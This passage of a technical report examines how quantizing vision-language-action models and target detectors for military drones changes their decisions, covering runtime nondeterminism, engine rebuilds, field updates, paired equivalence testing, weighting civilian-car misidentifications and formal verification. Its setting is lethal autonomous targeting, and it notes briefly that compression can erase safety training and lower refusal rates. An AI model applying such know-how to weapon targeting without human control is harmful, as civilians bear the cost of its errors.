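Rounding weights to 8 bits made little difference to any of the four models. Rounding activations to 8 bits as well was harmless for two models but severely hurt OpenVLA-OFT. The cause was its last layer, which outputs the movements directly and holds only 28,672 of the model's more than 7 billion weights. On another set of tasks, rounding only that layer cut success from 100% to 18%. Rounding only the other 441 layers kept success within 2.5 percentage points of the unrounded model on all four sets of tasks.

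π0.5 did not need the same precaution because its output layer tolerated rounding. Calibration also did not transfer between models. Calibrating with statistics from two robot episodes made several 4-bit versions of π0.5 usable but cut π0's success rate from 61.0% to 10.5%. *DA-PTQ* (2026) proposes a more general method that estimates how much each layer contributes to drift and keeps the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

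Xu, Jin and colleagues also retrained π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT for a real Franka robot arm and ran 50 trials of each version on each of two tasks. With 8-bit weights, success rates stayed within 6 percentage points of the 16-bit versions, whether or not they also rounded the activations. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, π0.5 succeeded in only 22% and 32% of trials on the two tasks, although the same setting had not lowered its success rate in simulation. The tasks and weights differed from those used in simulation, so the move to a physical robot may not be the only reason for the gap.

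Chen and colleagues' 2-bit version of π0.5 did much better on a different real arm, succeeding in 58 of 75 trials, compared with 59 for the full model. The quantization method can also affect the result. On the Pick-and-Can benchmark task in *QuantVLA* (2026), a full model succeeded in 31 of 50 trials. A version with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations succeeded in 16 when quantized with a standard method and 27 with the paper's own method. Both studies had so few trials that a true difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected.

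Ordinary test conditions can also hide a loss in performance. Chen and colleagues compressed π0.5 to 2 bits with an existing method, QuIP#, and it completed 96.3% of the standard LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.4% for the full model. When they moved the camera or changed the arm's starting position, the 2-bit version completed 66.2% and the full model 76.5%. The second comparison is more relevant to drones, because a drone rarely sees a scene from the angle in its training data.

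### Longer tasks and tool calls

In these results, quantization did not consistently hurt longer tasks most, as it would if errors simply accumulated. With 3-bit weights, OpenVLA-OFT completed 8.0% of the longest LIBERO tasks and more than 70% of the others. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it completed 76.0% of the longest tasks and at most 21.5% of the others. Xu, Jin and colleagues used a separately trained model for each set of tasks, so these differences may come from the models rather than the length of the tasks. X-VLA was also tested on chains of five tasks, and rounding its weights to 4 bits reduced the average number completed only from 4.28 to 4.20.

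Language models that plan often work by calling tools, such as a map search or a database query. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) found that quantization preserves this ability better than pruning does. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on simulated customer-service requests, with 456 episodes for each version, and found that failed calls can become much more common while the final score stays steady. For the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model on telecom requests, 4-bit rounding lowered the score only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of tool calls that named a tool the model did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%.

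The score held up because the benchmark allows ten failed calls in each episode, and the model usually recovered. When Jang and colleagues counted only episodes with at most two failed calls as successes, the gap between the full and 4-bit models grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. The full model had also called almost every nonexistent tool that the 4-bit model called, so testers could have learned what to look for from the full model's logs. Failed calls rose significantly in only two of ten combinations of model and task.

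How well a mission can tolerate mistakes matters as much as how often they occur, because a drone can repeat a failed map search but can't take back a munition it has released.

### When a faster model performs better

A model that answers sooner acts on a more recent picture. Suppose a drone flying at 20 meters a second first sees a wire 12 meters ahead and needs 9 meters to swerve. That leaves 3 meters, or 150 milliseconds, to choose a new path. If the full model takes 180 milliseconds, the drone hits the wire every time. A compressed version that runs a third faster takes 135 milliseconds, so the drone can avoid the wire, even if this version sometimes chooses a worse path elsewhere. A drone with the slower model could fly more slowly or hover while it waits, but Liu and colleagues point out that frequent interruptions reduce its average speed and the efficiency of the mission.

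Compression does not always make these models faster. Xu, Jin and colleagues measured OpenVLA-OFT on an RTX 4090 graphics card with only its language model quantized. The 16-bit version took 140 milliseconds to compute a new set of movements, while four quantized versions took between 153 and 380 milliseconds. One likely reason is that OpenVLA-OFT computes the whole set at once, whereas a chat model rereads its weights for every token. Smaller weights therefore save OpenVLA-OFT less time, and it still has to convert them.

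Software written for the purpose does better. Chen and colleagues reduced the time from 81.6 to 74.6 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. *FoldQuantVLA* (2026) reports that 4-bit weights and activations made models 1.20 to 1.33 times as fast on a Jetson Orin as optimized floating-point versions. Cutting a 100-millisecond delay by a factor of 1.33 lets a drone flying at 20 meters a second respond half a meter sooner, which is useful near an obstacle but unimportant on a long flight over open ground. Simulated benchmarks usually pause the scene while the model computes, so their success rates don't reflect the added speed.

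Memory can matter more than speed. Akbari, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *ActQuant*, note that OpenVLA-OFT needs about 14 GB for its 16-bit weights, while Jetson Orin boards typically have 8 to 16 GB in total. They compressed the model's vision and language parts from 14.3 to 2.7 GB, and it still completed 90.1% of the standard LIBERO tasks. If the full model can't run on the drone, the developer can use the compressed model, a smaller model trained at that size, or a radio link to a distant computer. The compressed model may be the best of the three, even though it sometimes acts differently from the original.

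## Chips, runtimes and field updates

Two drones with the same compressed weights can produce different outputs, because the outputs also depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers, how the software resizes camera images, and how many frames the chip has time to process.

### From the training framework to the chip

Suppose a developer trains a detector in PyTorch and wants to run it on a drone's Jetson. The developer first exports it to ONNX, a file format that stores a network's operations and weights so that different programs can read them. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* describes the next steps. A builder reads the network and chooses a kernel, a small program that does the arithmetic on the graphics processor, for each layer. It saves the result as an engine, a file made for that type of processor. On the drone, the runtime loads the engine and runs it on each image.

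A network can change during conversion if the chip doesn't support one of the network's operations. The developer may replace that operation with an approximation, or another processor may have to run it. With Google's EdgeTPU, the chip in Nedelcu and Florea's tests, the board's main processor takes over at the first unsupported operation. According to the chip maker STMicroelectronics, the main processor then runs everything that follows, even operations the EdgeTPU supports. JeVois, which makes small smart cameras, warns that such a conversion can appear to succeed but produce a network that runs very slowly.

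The builder also merges neighboring operations to save time, a step called fusion. Suppose one layer computes wx, and the next subtracts a, divides by d, multiplies by g and adds b. The builder can replace both with w′x + b′, where w′ = gw/d and b′ = b − ga/d. The two forms are algebraically equal, but the chip no longer rounds the intermediate result, so the last digits of the output can change.

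Kernels add numbers in different orders, so rounding can give them different results. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are much smaller, but they can still change which of two nearly tied outputs scores higher.

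Two 8-bit kernels can give different results because they can convert and round integer sums differently, even though the sums themselves are the same in any order of addition. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* cites an experiment by Chen, who changed only the 8-bit multiplication kernel in vLLM. Each kernel reproduced its own output exactly, but the two never generated the same text.

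Some of the largest changes in a model's behavior can come from outside the network. Suppose a camera produces images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the detector needs 640 by 640. One program shrinks the image to 640 by 360 and adds gray bars, while another stretches it to 640 by 640. A vehicle 60 pixels wide and 30 high becomes 20 by 10 in the first case and 20 by 18 in the second. If the detector was trained on images with bars, it may recognize the stretched vehicle less reliably.

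Box filtering may also depend on a separate settings file. Ultralytics, which publishes YOLO software, mentions this file in its instructions for Hailo chips, although its export tool now creates it automatically. If two boxes overlap by 0.55, non-maximum suppression removes one when the overlap limit is 0.50 and keeps both when it is 0.60. The second box may be a duplicate detection of the same vehicle or a different vehicle.

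Heat and low power reduce the number of images the detector can process. If a chip slows from 30 to 45 milliseconds per image, it can process only about 22 of the 30 frames the camera records each second. A drone flying at 20 meters a second then covers 90 centimeters between processed images instead of 67. Scaleout reports a steady 30 milliseconds for its Airolit drone, but overheating was unlikely at −18 °C, so this is weak evidence of how the drone would perform in summer.

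### Decisions that change without quantization

When testers compare a compressed model with the original, they often run the two on different software, so they may blame rounding for changes that the software caused. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the effects of rounding and software separately. They used two Cloudflare language models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that pick one answer from a fixed list. They tested every version on the same 2,400 questions, 200 from each of 12 public tests, on a desktop computer with Nvidia's GB10 chip. The table shows how many answers changed.

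| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Software, from transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Software, from transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| Quantization to 8 bits in llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
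| Quantization to 8 bits in vLLM (FP8) | 51 | 39 |
| Quantization to 4 bits in llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
| Quantization to 4 bits in vLLM (NVFP4) | 139 | 136 |

Transformers is a widely used Python library. A batch is a group of inputs that the software processes together. A user could make the kernel change by accident, because the installed packages determined which kernel the library used, and the version in the study did not show which one was in use.

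Before analyzing the results, Blagojevich and Sunderland predicted that 8-bit FP8 would change no more decisions than a restart, and that switching software would change at least as many as 8-bit quantization. Both predictions were wrong. Every 4-bit version clearly changed more decisions than any cause other than quantization did. The 8-bit versions did so in 29 of 32 comparisons, and all three exceptions involved Q8_0.

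The *noise floor* is the number of decisions that change even when the model's precision stays the same. Testers should subtract it from the number of decisions that change after quantization, because otherwise an unstable program makes the compressed model look worse than it is. For the 9B model in vLLM, 8-bit quantization changed 51 decisions and restarting the 8-bit version changed 5. The difference is 46 decisions, or 1.92% of the 2,400.

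Subtracting restart noise from the flip rate gives only a rough estimate of quantization's effect, because the two kinds of error can cancel. If they are independent, the squares of their sizes add, as they do when developers stack compression methods. Removing restart noise would then lower the 9B model's 4-bit flip rate from 5.8% to about 5.7%, rather than to the 5.0% that subtraction gives. The 27B model's results are consistent with this. Restarting its 4-bit version changed which answers flipped but hardly changed how many, with three runs differing from the original on 137, 139 and 137 decisions.

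Measuring the floor from a single restart can also give the wrong value. The second and third runs of that 4-bit version differed from each other on only 4 decisions, but each differed from the first run on 22. The first run had compiled the model from scratch and processed a longer list of questions, and the study could not separate these two causes. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore recommend restarting several times and using the largest difference as the floor.

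Both versions should also run in the same software. The 8-bit 9B model in vLLM and the 16-bit original in the transformers library differed on 47 decisions. When both ran in vLLM, they differed on 51. The first count was lower because some effects of the different software canceled effects of the rounding.

On the full set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M version of the 27B model lost 436 correct answers and gained 430, so most of the changes again did not show up in its accuracy.

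### A drone that handles one image at a time

A server combines requests from many users into batches, and in this study vLLM had 16 requests in progress at once. A drone with one camera usually processes one image at a time, so changes in batching should not affect it. The closest match in the study is llama.cpp, which handled one question at a time. It gave identical results after a restart in all 2,400 decisions, though the true rate of changes could still be as high as 0.15%. A drone that processes images from several cameras together is more like the server, and NVIDIA warns that an image's position in a batch can alter the output.

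The effects of switching software and kernels carry over to drones. A developer who tests a detector in PyTorch and flies it in TensorRT has switched software, even if every number stays at 16 bits. In the study, such a switch changed at most 0.67% of the 2,400 decisions, but the effect can be much larger. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, who found that benchmark scores differed by up to 16.6 points across five programs.

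An onboard language model's output can also vary between runs if the model reuses stored computation for text it has already read. The study cites Patodiya, who found that this reuse made repeated runs diverge in 37.4% of multi-step tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at 4 bits. Without the reuse, repeated runs were identical. An integrator can turn it off, but the model will then respond more slowly.

These numbers come from two related language models on one desktop chip, so they can't supply the floor for an image detector on a Jetson, which may not be zero. In *Same input buffer + same HEF → output changes between runs*, an unverified post on the chip maker Hailo's forum, a developer reports that outputs changed for one fixed input at a batch size of one. The cause is unknown. Running a few thousand recorded images twice on the actual board would show whether its outputs also change.

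### Rebuilding an engine or moving it to another board

NVIDIA's builder times the available kernels and generally keeps the fastest combination. When two are almost equally fast, other work on the processor or a change in clock speed can decide between them. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* warns that repeated builds of the same network therefore typically do not give bit-identical results. In older releases the difference could be larger because, according to NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*, two kernels could even run at different precisions. Since version 11.0, the model has to specify the precision of every tensor.

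A developer reported on Nvidia's forum, in *Non-deterministic TensorRT engine building*, that building the same quantization-aware-trained detector several times on one device produced engines that gave different results for the same image. The developer was using the much older TensorRT 7.1.2, and the post doesn't say how large the differences were. Nvidia's remedy is an editable timing cache, a file that records the chosen kernels and can make the builder reuse them.

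A finished engine is more predictable. NVIDIA states that the engine gives the same output for the same input in the same runtime environment, except when the network contains a layer that generates random numbers or one that writes several values to the same position. Restarting a drone therefore should not change its detector's output, but rebuilding the engine might.

An engine built on one device also may not work on another. By default, NVIDIA guarantees an engine only on the operating system, processor architecture, graphics processor model and TensorRT version it was built with. Developers can relax some of these limits on other hardware, but JetPack, the software for Jetson boards, does not support engines that work across different types of device, according to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*. The runtime won't load an engine if its version or the processor's generation doesn't match.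 If only the number of processing units or the cache size differs, the runtime loads the engine with a warning.

Intel has similar rules for its reprogrammable chips. Its *FPGA AI Suite Handbook* (2025) requires the compiler, the runtime and the design loaded onto the chip to have matching versions. The runtime checks a build hash, a short code computed when the design was compiled, and aborts if it does not match. Qualcomm is more permissive, and its *Offline Graph Caching for DSP Runtime on HTP* allows a file prepared for one chip to run on another, depending on the two chips' memory, architecture and features.

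These checks catch many installation mistakes before flight, but they show only that the engine can run on the chip. A detector that lost five points of accuracy in conversion would still pass all of them.

### New models from the field

Scaleout wants to retrain its models during operations, because camouflage, weather and new types of target make an old model less accurate. It uses federated learning. Each ground station trains a model on its own battalion's data and shares only the changes to the model. The system then combines these changes into a common model. The company says its software can package the new version and push it to single drones or swarms "without manual intervention".

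Scaleout has shown parts of this process. Tom's Hardware describes a test with the Swedish Air Force in which engineers cut the connection to one of two ground nodes. The node kept detecting objects and learning while offline, and sent its model updates after it reconnected. Adaptation within a day is still a goal. In remarks relayed by TecnoAndroid, Hellander spoke conditionally about releasing several versions in a day, and he gave no measurement of how much the new versions improve.

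Each update must also be compressed again, which can erase what the retraining added, just as it can erase safety training. In the four-weight example, 4-bit rounding turned the weight of 0.05 into zero. Suppose one station has 9,000 images and leaves that weight at 0.05, while another has 1,000 images of a new camouflage and raises it to 0.11. The average weighted by number of images is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.056. That is just below half the scale, so the weight still rounds to zero and the drones receive no change in it. The updated full model may therefore recognize the camouflage while the compressed one does not.

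Test results for the previous version lose much of their value once the weights change. New weights need new scales, new activation ranges and a new engine, and in Rane's tests, changing only the calibration data changed which images flipped. A unit with three types of board that releases four versions in a day has 12 new engines to test. If testing a version takes longer than the time between releases, the unit must either delay updates or fly models it has not fully tested.

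Drones that are out of contact will miss updates, so a swarm can contain several versions at once. Automatic distribution also creates a security risk, since one malicious file could reach every drone in the swarm. NVIDIA warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted code. For servers that several customers share, it recommends sending engines over a signed channel that detects tampering, and a swarm needs at least that much protection.

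### Recording which artifact flew

After a drone attacks the wrong vehicle, investigators need to know exactly what the drone was running. A file hash identifies this better than a version name such as "detector 5", which builds for different boards may share. The hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. But the hash doesn't show which weights or calibration images were used to build the engine, so the developer has to record them with the hash at build time.

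| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the full weights, compressed weights and engine | Identify each file and link it to its source |
| Compression settings and calibration images | Determine the rounding scales and activation ranges |
| Compiler version, build settings, timing cache and logs | Show which kernels the builder chose |
| Runtime, driver and operating system versions | Can change the output or prevent the engine from loading |
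| Chip model, and power mode during the build and the flight | Affect the choice of kernels and the frame rate |
| Resizing code, confidence threshold and overlap limit | Alter detections without changing the engine |
| Time of installation and version running at takeoff | Separate updated drones from those that missed an update |

The compilers produce part of this record. Google's compiler always logs which operations will run on the Edge TPU, according to Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler*. Nvidia's *Optimizing Builder Performance* describes the contents of the timing cache as specific to the device, software versions and build settings, so the cache is useful only with a record of those details. The developer should also keep the engine file, since a rebuild from the same weights may not reproduce it.

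Even with the right engine, investigators may be unable to reproduce a missed detection if the chip was overheating at the time. They would also need a flight log of the chip's temperature, clock speed and skipped frames.

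## Testing the compressed model against the original

The simplest position is that none of the original model's test results still hold after compression, so testers should rely only on tests of the model as fielded. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit version of a 70-billion-weight Llama model in vLLM, and its benchmark accuracy fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. The same file did much better in another program, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. A tester who used only the other program would have approved a file that failed in vLLM.

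A board that needs 30 milliseconds per image can process 5,000 recorded scenes in two and a half minutes, so a developer can test every new engine on them. Live trials take far longer, and no test range could repeat them for each release if developers issued several versions a day, as Scaleout hopes to. Testers therefore want to show that the compressed model behaves enough like the full model for the full model's live results to apply to it.

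Suppose trials show that the original model finds at least 88% of vehicles, and a comparison of the two models shows that the compressed model's detection rate is at most one percentage point lower, each with 95% confidence. Together, these results imply that the compressed model finds at least 87% of vehicles. Each result has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in this conclusion is at least 90%. The argument fails if the comparison used easier scenes than the trials did.

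### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In a paired comparison, testers count the losses (only the full model is right) and the gains (only the compressed model is right). The standard tool for such counts is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. If the models are equally accurate, each changed result is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is

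(b − c)²/(b + c),

and by convention a value above 3.84 is significant, because equally accurate models would exceed it only about 5% of the time.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives two comparisons in which one model is 99.7% accurate on 10,000 items and the other 99.6%. In the first comparison, only the first model is right on 11 items and only the second is right on 1, so the statistic is 100/12, or 8.3, which is significant. In the second, the counts are 25 and 15, and the statistic is only 2.5. The accuracies are the same in both comparisons, but the first gives much stronger evidence of a real difference between the models.

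In the earlier example of 40 losses and 38 gains, the statistic is 4/78, or 0.05, which is not significant. This does not show that the two models are equally good, because almost any model, even a much worse one, can get a non-significant result if the test uses few enough scenes. Suppose a tester uses only 200 scenes and counts 10 losses and 4 gains. Accuracy has fallen by 3 points, but the statistic is 2.6, which is also not significant. The 90% interval for the change runs from −6.1 to +0.1 points, so a six-point loss is still plausible.

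*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original. No claim came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with item-by-item results for the tasks on which it rested. Without those results, an integrator could not check any of the claims with a paired test. Singh concludes that the published evidence is insufficient, not that the claims are false.

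A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. When Kübler and colleagues stored the attention cache of a 70-billion-weight model in 8 bits, accuracy over 20,282 questions fell by 0.29 points, a significant drop. Their standard error implies a 90% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.52 points for the loss. The model had almost certainly become worse, but a user willing to lose one point could still accept it.

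### Equivalence testing

In an equivalence test, the tester first declares a margin, the largest acceptable difference in accuracy. (This is unrelated to the margin between two scores.) The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One test has to rule out a loss larger than the margin, and the other has to rule out a gain that large. At the usual 5% level, the model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies inside the margin. A tester who doesn't mind a large gain can check only the lower end of the interval.

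For paired results, the interval is approximately

d ± 1.645 × √((p − d²)/n),

where d is the change in accuracy, p is the share of scenes that are losses or gains, and n is the number of scenes. The table applies this to the earlier example and to a test four times as large with the same rates.

| Scenes | Losses | Gains | Change | 90% interval | Within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 38 | −0.2 points | −1.7 to +1.3 | Not shown |
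| 4,000 | 160 | 152 | −0.2 points | −0.9 to +0.5 | Yes |

In the first test, 1,000 scenes are too few to decide whether the compressed model is acceptable. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) uses three verdicts to allow for such cases: equivalent, meaningfully worse and inconclusive. The study tested whether steering language models reduced their capability more after quantization. With a margin of 3 points, every result for a single model was inconclusive. The 8-bit results fell inside the margin only when the researchers pooled the models. An integrator who plans to deploy one of those models could not rely on the pooled result, because that model may have got worse even though the average stayed within the margin.

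Testers should calculate the number of scenes before they start. Singh gives the formula

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m)²,

where m is the margin. With p = 0.078 and m = 0.01, it gives about 4,800 scenes. Singh describes this as enough for an 80% chance of passing when the two models are equally accurate. But the model has to pass both one-sided tests, which lowers the chance to about 60%. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the requirement to about 6,700 scenes. If the compressed model is really 0.2 points worse, it needs about 7,900. By the same arithmetic, the 4,000-scene test in the table was lucky, since a fresh set of 4,000 scenes would produce a pass less than half the time.

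The number of test scenes needed depends on how often the two models' results differ, not directly on how hard the scenes are. Singh found that compressed and full language models typically differed on 14% of questions in MMLU but only about 5% in GPQA, a harder set of science questions. Certifying a model on MMLU therefore takes almost three times as many questions as certifying it on GPQA. Without pairing the two models' results question by question, MMLU would require 3.6 times as many questions again.

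The scoring rules have to stay fixed too. In one of Singh's tests, changing only the software that extracts the final answer from a model's text raised the model's measured accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical text. Scoring the two versions of a detector with different overlap limits would be an equivalent mistake.

A finding that a compressed model is equivalent to the original applies only to the build that was tested. Singh compared GPTQ and AWQ versions of the same models, changing only the sample of calibration text that both methods used. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. A developer who recalibrates a model therefore has to repeat the test, even if the method and the number of bits stay the same.

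### Bounding a rare harmful flip

An equivalence test covers average accuracy, but a commander may care more about one kind of error, such as the compressed model labeling an ambulance as an armored vehicle when the original did not. Suppose testers run both models on 3,000 scenes and find no such error. The true error rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 3,000 scenes, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

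That may still be too high. If 200 drones each make 50 such decisions, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 would produce nearly 10 harmful flips. One flip in the 3,000 scenes would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 1,000. Live trials give much weaker limits. Sixty flights with no failures rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

The rule also requires independent scenes. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but these may show the same few vehicles from nearly the same angle, so testers should count encounters with different vehicles instead of frames. The limit also holds only for scenes like those in the test, so a test on 3,000 summer scenes gives no limit for snow.

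The test is also weaker for rare objects. If only 30 of the 3,000 scenes contain an ambulance, finding no harmful flips in those 30 puts the upper limit on their rate for ambulances at about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 independent ambulance scenes.

### Choosing the scenes

McNemar's test uses only the scenes that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues therefore looked for questions whose results were likely to change after compression. They ran the full Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its choice of words, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. The remaining 6,807 questions included 86% of those whose results changed with 4-bit weights and 89% of those whose results changed with an 8-bit attention cache.

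A drone developer could search recorded flights for scenes in which the full model's top two labels have close scores, or in which a detection barely passes the threshold. This search doesn't require human labeling, so it can cover far more footage than people could check. Compression also flips some confident decisions, so the test needs ordinary scenes as well.

Testing selected scenes exaggerates the overall flip rate, so testers have to correct for the selection. Suppose 5% of a developer's recordings have narrow margins. The developer tests 1,000 of these and finds 200 flips, then tests 1,000 of the others and finds one. The raw rate is 10%, but the estimate for all recordings is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%.

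Besides scenes with narrow margins, testers should include scenes with rare objects that would be serious to misidentify, such as ambulances, school buses and vehicles carrying wounded soldiers. They should also add recordings from the area and season of the planned mission, because the vehicles, camouflage and weather there may differ from those in the standard test set. For a language model, they should write orders like those it will receive, both lawful and prohibited. Kadadekar's screen of refusal wording and an 8-bit control like Kaya's can help with these tests.

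### Weighing flips by their consequences

McNemar's test gives equal weight to every case that the original model got right and the compressed model gets wrong. In a weapon, mistaking a civilian car for a target can kill the people in it, while missing a target may only waste a flight. Testers can give each kind of label change a weight, multiply it by the number of such changes, and add the results.

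| Change in label | Weight | Flips in version A | Flips in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian car to target | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Target to civilian car | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| One type of tank to another | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| **Total flips** | | **34** | **48** |
| **Weighted total** | | **510** | **287** |

Version B changes more decisions but has the lower weighted total. If the drone is defending troops from an approaching column, a missed target can also lead to deaths. Raising the weight for missed targets from 5 to 50 changes the totals to 1,410 for A and 1,862 for B, which makes A the better choice. The weights are a judgment about the mission and can't be derived from statistics. Commanders and their legal advisers should set them before anyone sees the results, or a developer could choose weights that favor the version they prefer.

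Weighted totals are also uncertain, because they depend mostly on a few rare flips. A count of four is compatible with an expected number between about 1.4 and 9.2, and a count of one with an expected number between about 0.05 and 4.7. These ranges overlap, so the testers can't yet tell which version would mislabel fewer civilian cars. They need to test more scenes with civilian cars, because a more elaborate formula wouldn't reduce the uncertainty.

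Kübler and colleagues argue against using flips to judge whether a model has become worse. Restarting the full model, or running it with different software or hardware, changed the scores of 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers without significantly reducing accuracy. They are right for that purpose, since answers flip even when the model has not been compressed. But average accuracy does not show whether the new errors involve tanks or ambulances, so testers of a weapon need to measure both accuracy and flips.

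### Proofs about two networks

A test covers only the scenes that testers try. In formal verification, researchers try to prove that a property holds for every input in a region, such as every image in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than a small amount. They can verify one network on its own, or prove a limit on how far the compressed network's output can differ from the full network's.

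In the four-weight example, which is small enough to work through by hand, rounding to 4 bits changed the weights by +0.033, +0.006, −0.050 and 0. If each input can be up to 0.5 above or below its original value, the change in the sum is always between −0.123 and −0.034. The compressed model would therefore output "vehicle" throughout the region if the full model's sum were above 0.123 throughout it. The full model's sum is only 0.026 at the center, so it does not meet this condition.

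Calculating a range for each network separately and then subtracting gives a far looser result, because it treats the two networks as if they could receive different inputs. Over the same region, the full sum runs from −0.614 to 0.666 and the 4-bit sum from −0.681 to 0.576, so subtracting the ranges gives a change anywhere from −1.347 to 1.190. A useful verifier has to account for both networks receiving the same input.

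*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name that tries to prove that the outputs of a network with rounded weights and activations stay within a chosen limit of the original's. The tool first calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the difference between the two networks. If this range is inside the limit, the proof is complete. If not, the range may be too loose, so the tool translates both networks into a system of equations and inequalities. A solver then searches for an input that breaks the limit. It either finds one, proves that none exists or runs out of time.

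Zhang and colleagues tested ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They used 4 to 10 bits and allowed an hour for each task. In the main comparison, the first stage alone proved 60% of the tasks, and the complete procedure settled 89%. That comparison excluded their largest network, which had 4,890 neurons and about 4 million parameters. The first stage proved only 27 of 150 limits for that network's 8-bit version.

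A successful proof may not guarantee that the compressed model chooses the same label as the full model. For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds the change only in the score of the label that the full model chose. If that score falls by at most 0.05 but another label's score can rise by 0.20, the chosen label may still change. A guarantee based on the full model's margin needs a bound on the change in every label's score.

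### Why a proof for the full network does not carry over

A proof about the full network may not hold after quantization. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) explains that most verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but a quantized network rounds at every layer, so it computes a different function. The paper reports that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner built a network that satisfied or violated the same requirement depending on the number of bits, and found such discrepancies in practical networks too. Even 32-bit rounding can matter. Jia and Rinard found inputs that fooled the running version of a network whose idealized version had been proved robust.

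Proofs about quantized networks are also harder to obtain. Henzinger and colleagues showed that verifying these networks is PSPACE-hard when the requirements are stated in terms of bits, while the corresponding problem for idealized networks is NP-complete. Computer scientists widely believe that the first problem is harder, but nobody has proved it. Rounding adds to the practical difficulty because it turns an activation function's straight line into a staircase, which makes methods that work well on straight lines very slow. Henzinger and colleagues made verification more than a thousand times faster than earlier tools, but only for small networks.

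Work on quantization error still uses very small networks. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) compares a new method with the first stage of QEBVerif on ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. When each input could vary by 0.012, the better of the two methods limited the difference between the original and quantized networks' outputs to a range 1.4 wide on average. When each input could vary by 0.102, even the better result was 435 wide, which is of little use for guaranteeing a decision.

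Researchers attempt much larger networks when they verify one network at a time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters, a simplified YOLO detector and traffic-sign networks with up to 1.8 million parameters, nearly all stored in one bit each. Being listed does not mean that any tool verified the network. The tasks for the largest classifier range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

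Detectors are also harder to verify than their parameter counts suggest. An early layer that produces 16 channels of 320 by 320 values has more than 1.6 million activations, over 300 times as many as in the largest network Zhang and colleagues tried. Limits on pixel changes don't cover fog, camouflage or a new type of vehicle. Formal verification may be practical for a small drone control network, such as one that avoids collisions using a few sensor readings, but not yet for comparing a full target detector with its compressed version.

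Whether a proof holds also depends on the arithmetic of the software and chip. To check the inputs that competitors submit as violations, Ladner and colleagues run them in one fixed version of the software. They warn that inputs very close to a boundary may change category when the numerical details change. For those inputs, a proof about a network's equations may not hold on a drone's chip.

### Which evidence carries over

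Unless a row says otherwise, the table applies to models that are quantized but not pruned or distilled. A check means a test on the deployed version of the model.

| Evidence | Can testers reuse it? | Reason or check |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled test scenes | Yes | The labels describe the scenes, not the model. Testers must leave out any scenes that served as calibration data. |
| Tests of a separate program that blocks protected sites | Yes | The program does not use the model's weights. |
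| Average accuracy | With a check | A paired equivalence test must pass at a margin declared in advance. |
| Live trials | With a check | Recordings can show changed decisions. Simulated missions and a few flights are needed for situations that the compressed model causes itself. |
| List of known errors | With a check | Compression corrects some errors and adds others, so testers have to compare both models on the same scenes. |
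| Tests with adversarial patches | With a check | Rounding probably leaves strong patches effective, but a patch that brings a score close to the threshold may start or stop working. |
| Confidence calibration and thresholds | No, redo | Scores can shift while accuracy stays the same. |
| Refusal rates | No, redo | Refusals can fall sharply while ordinary tasks show no loss. |
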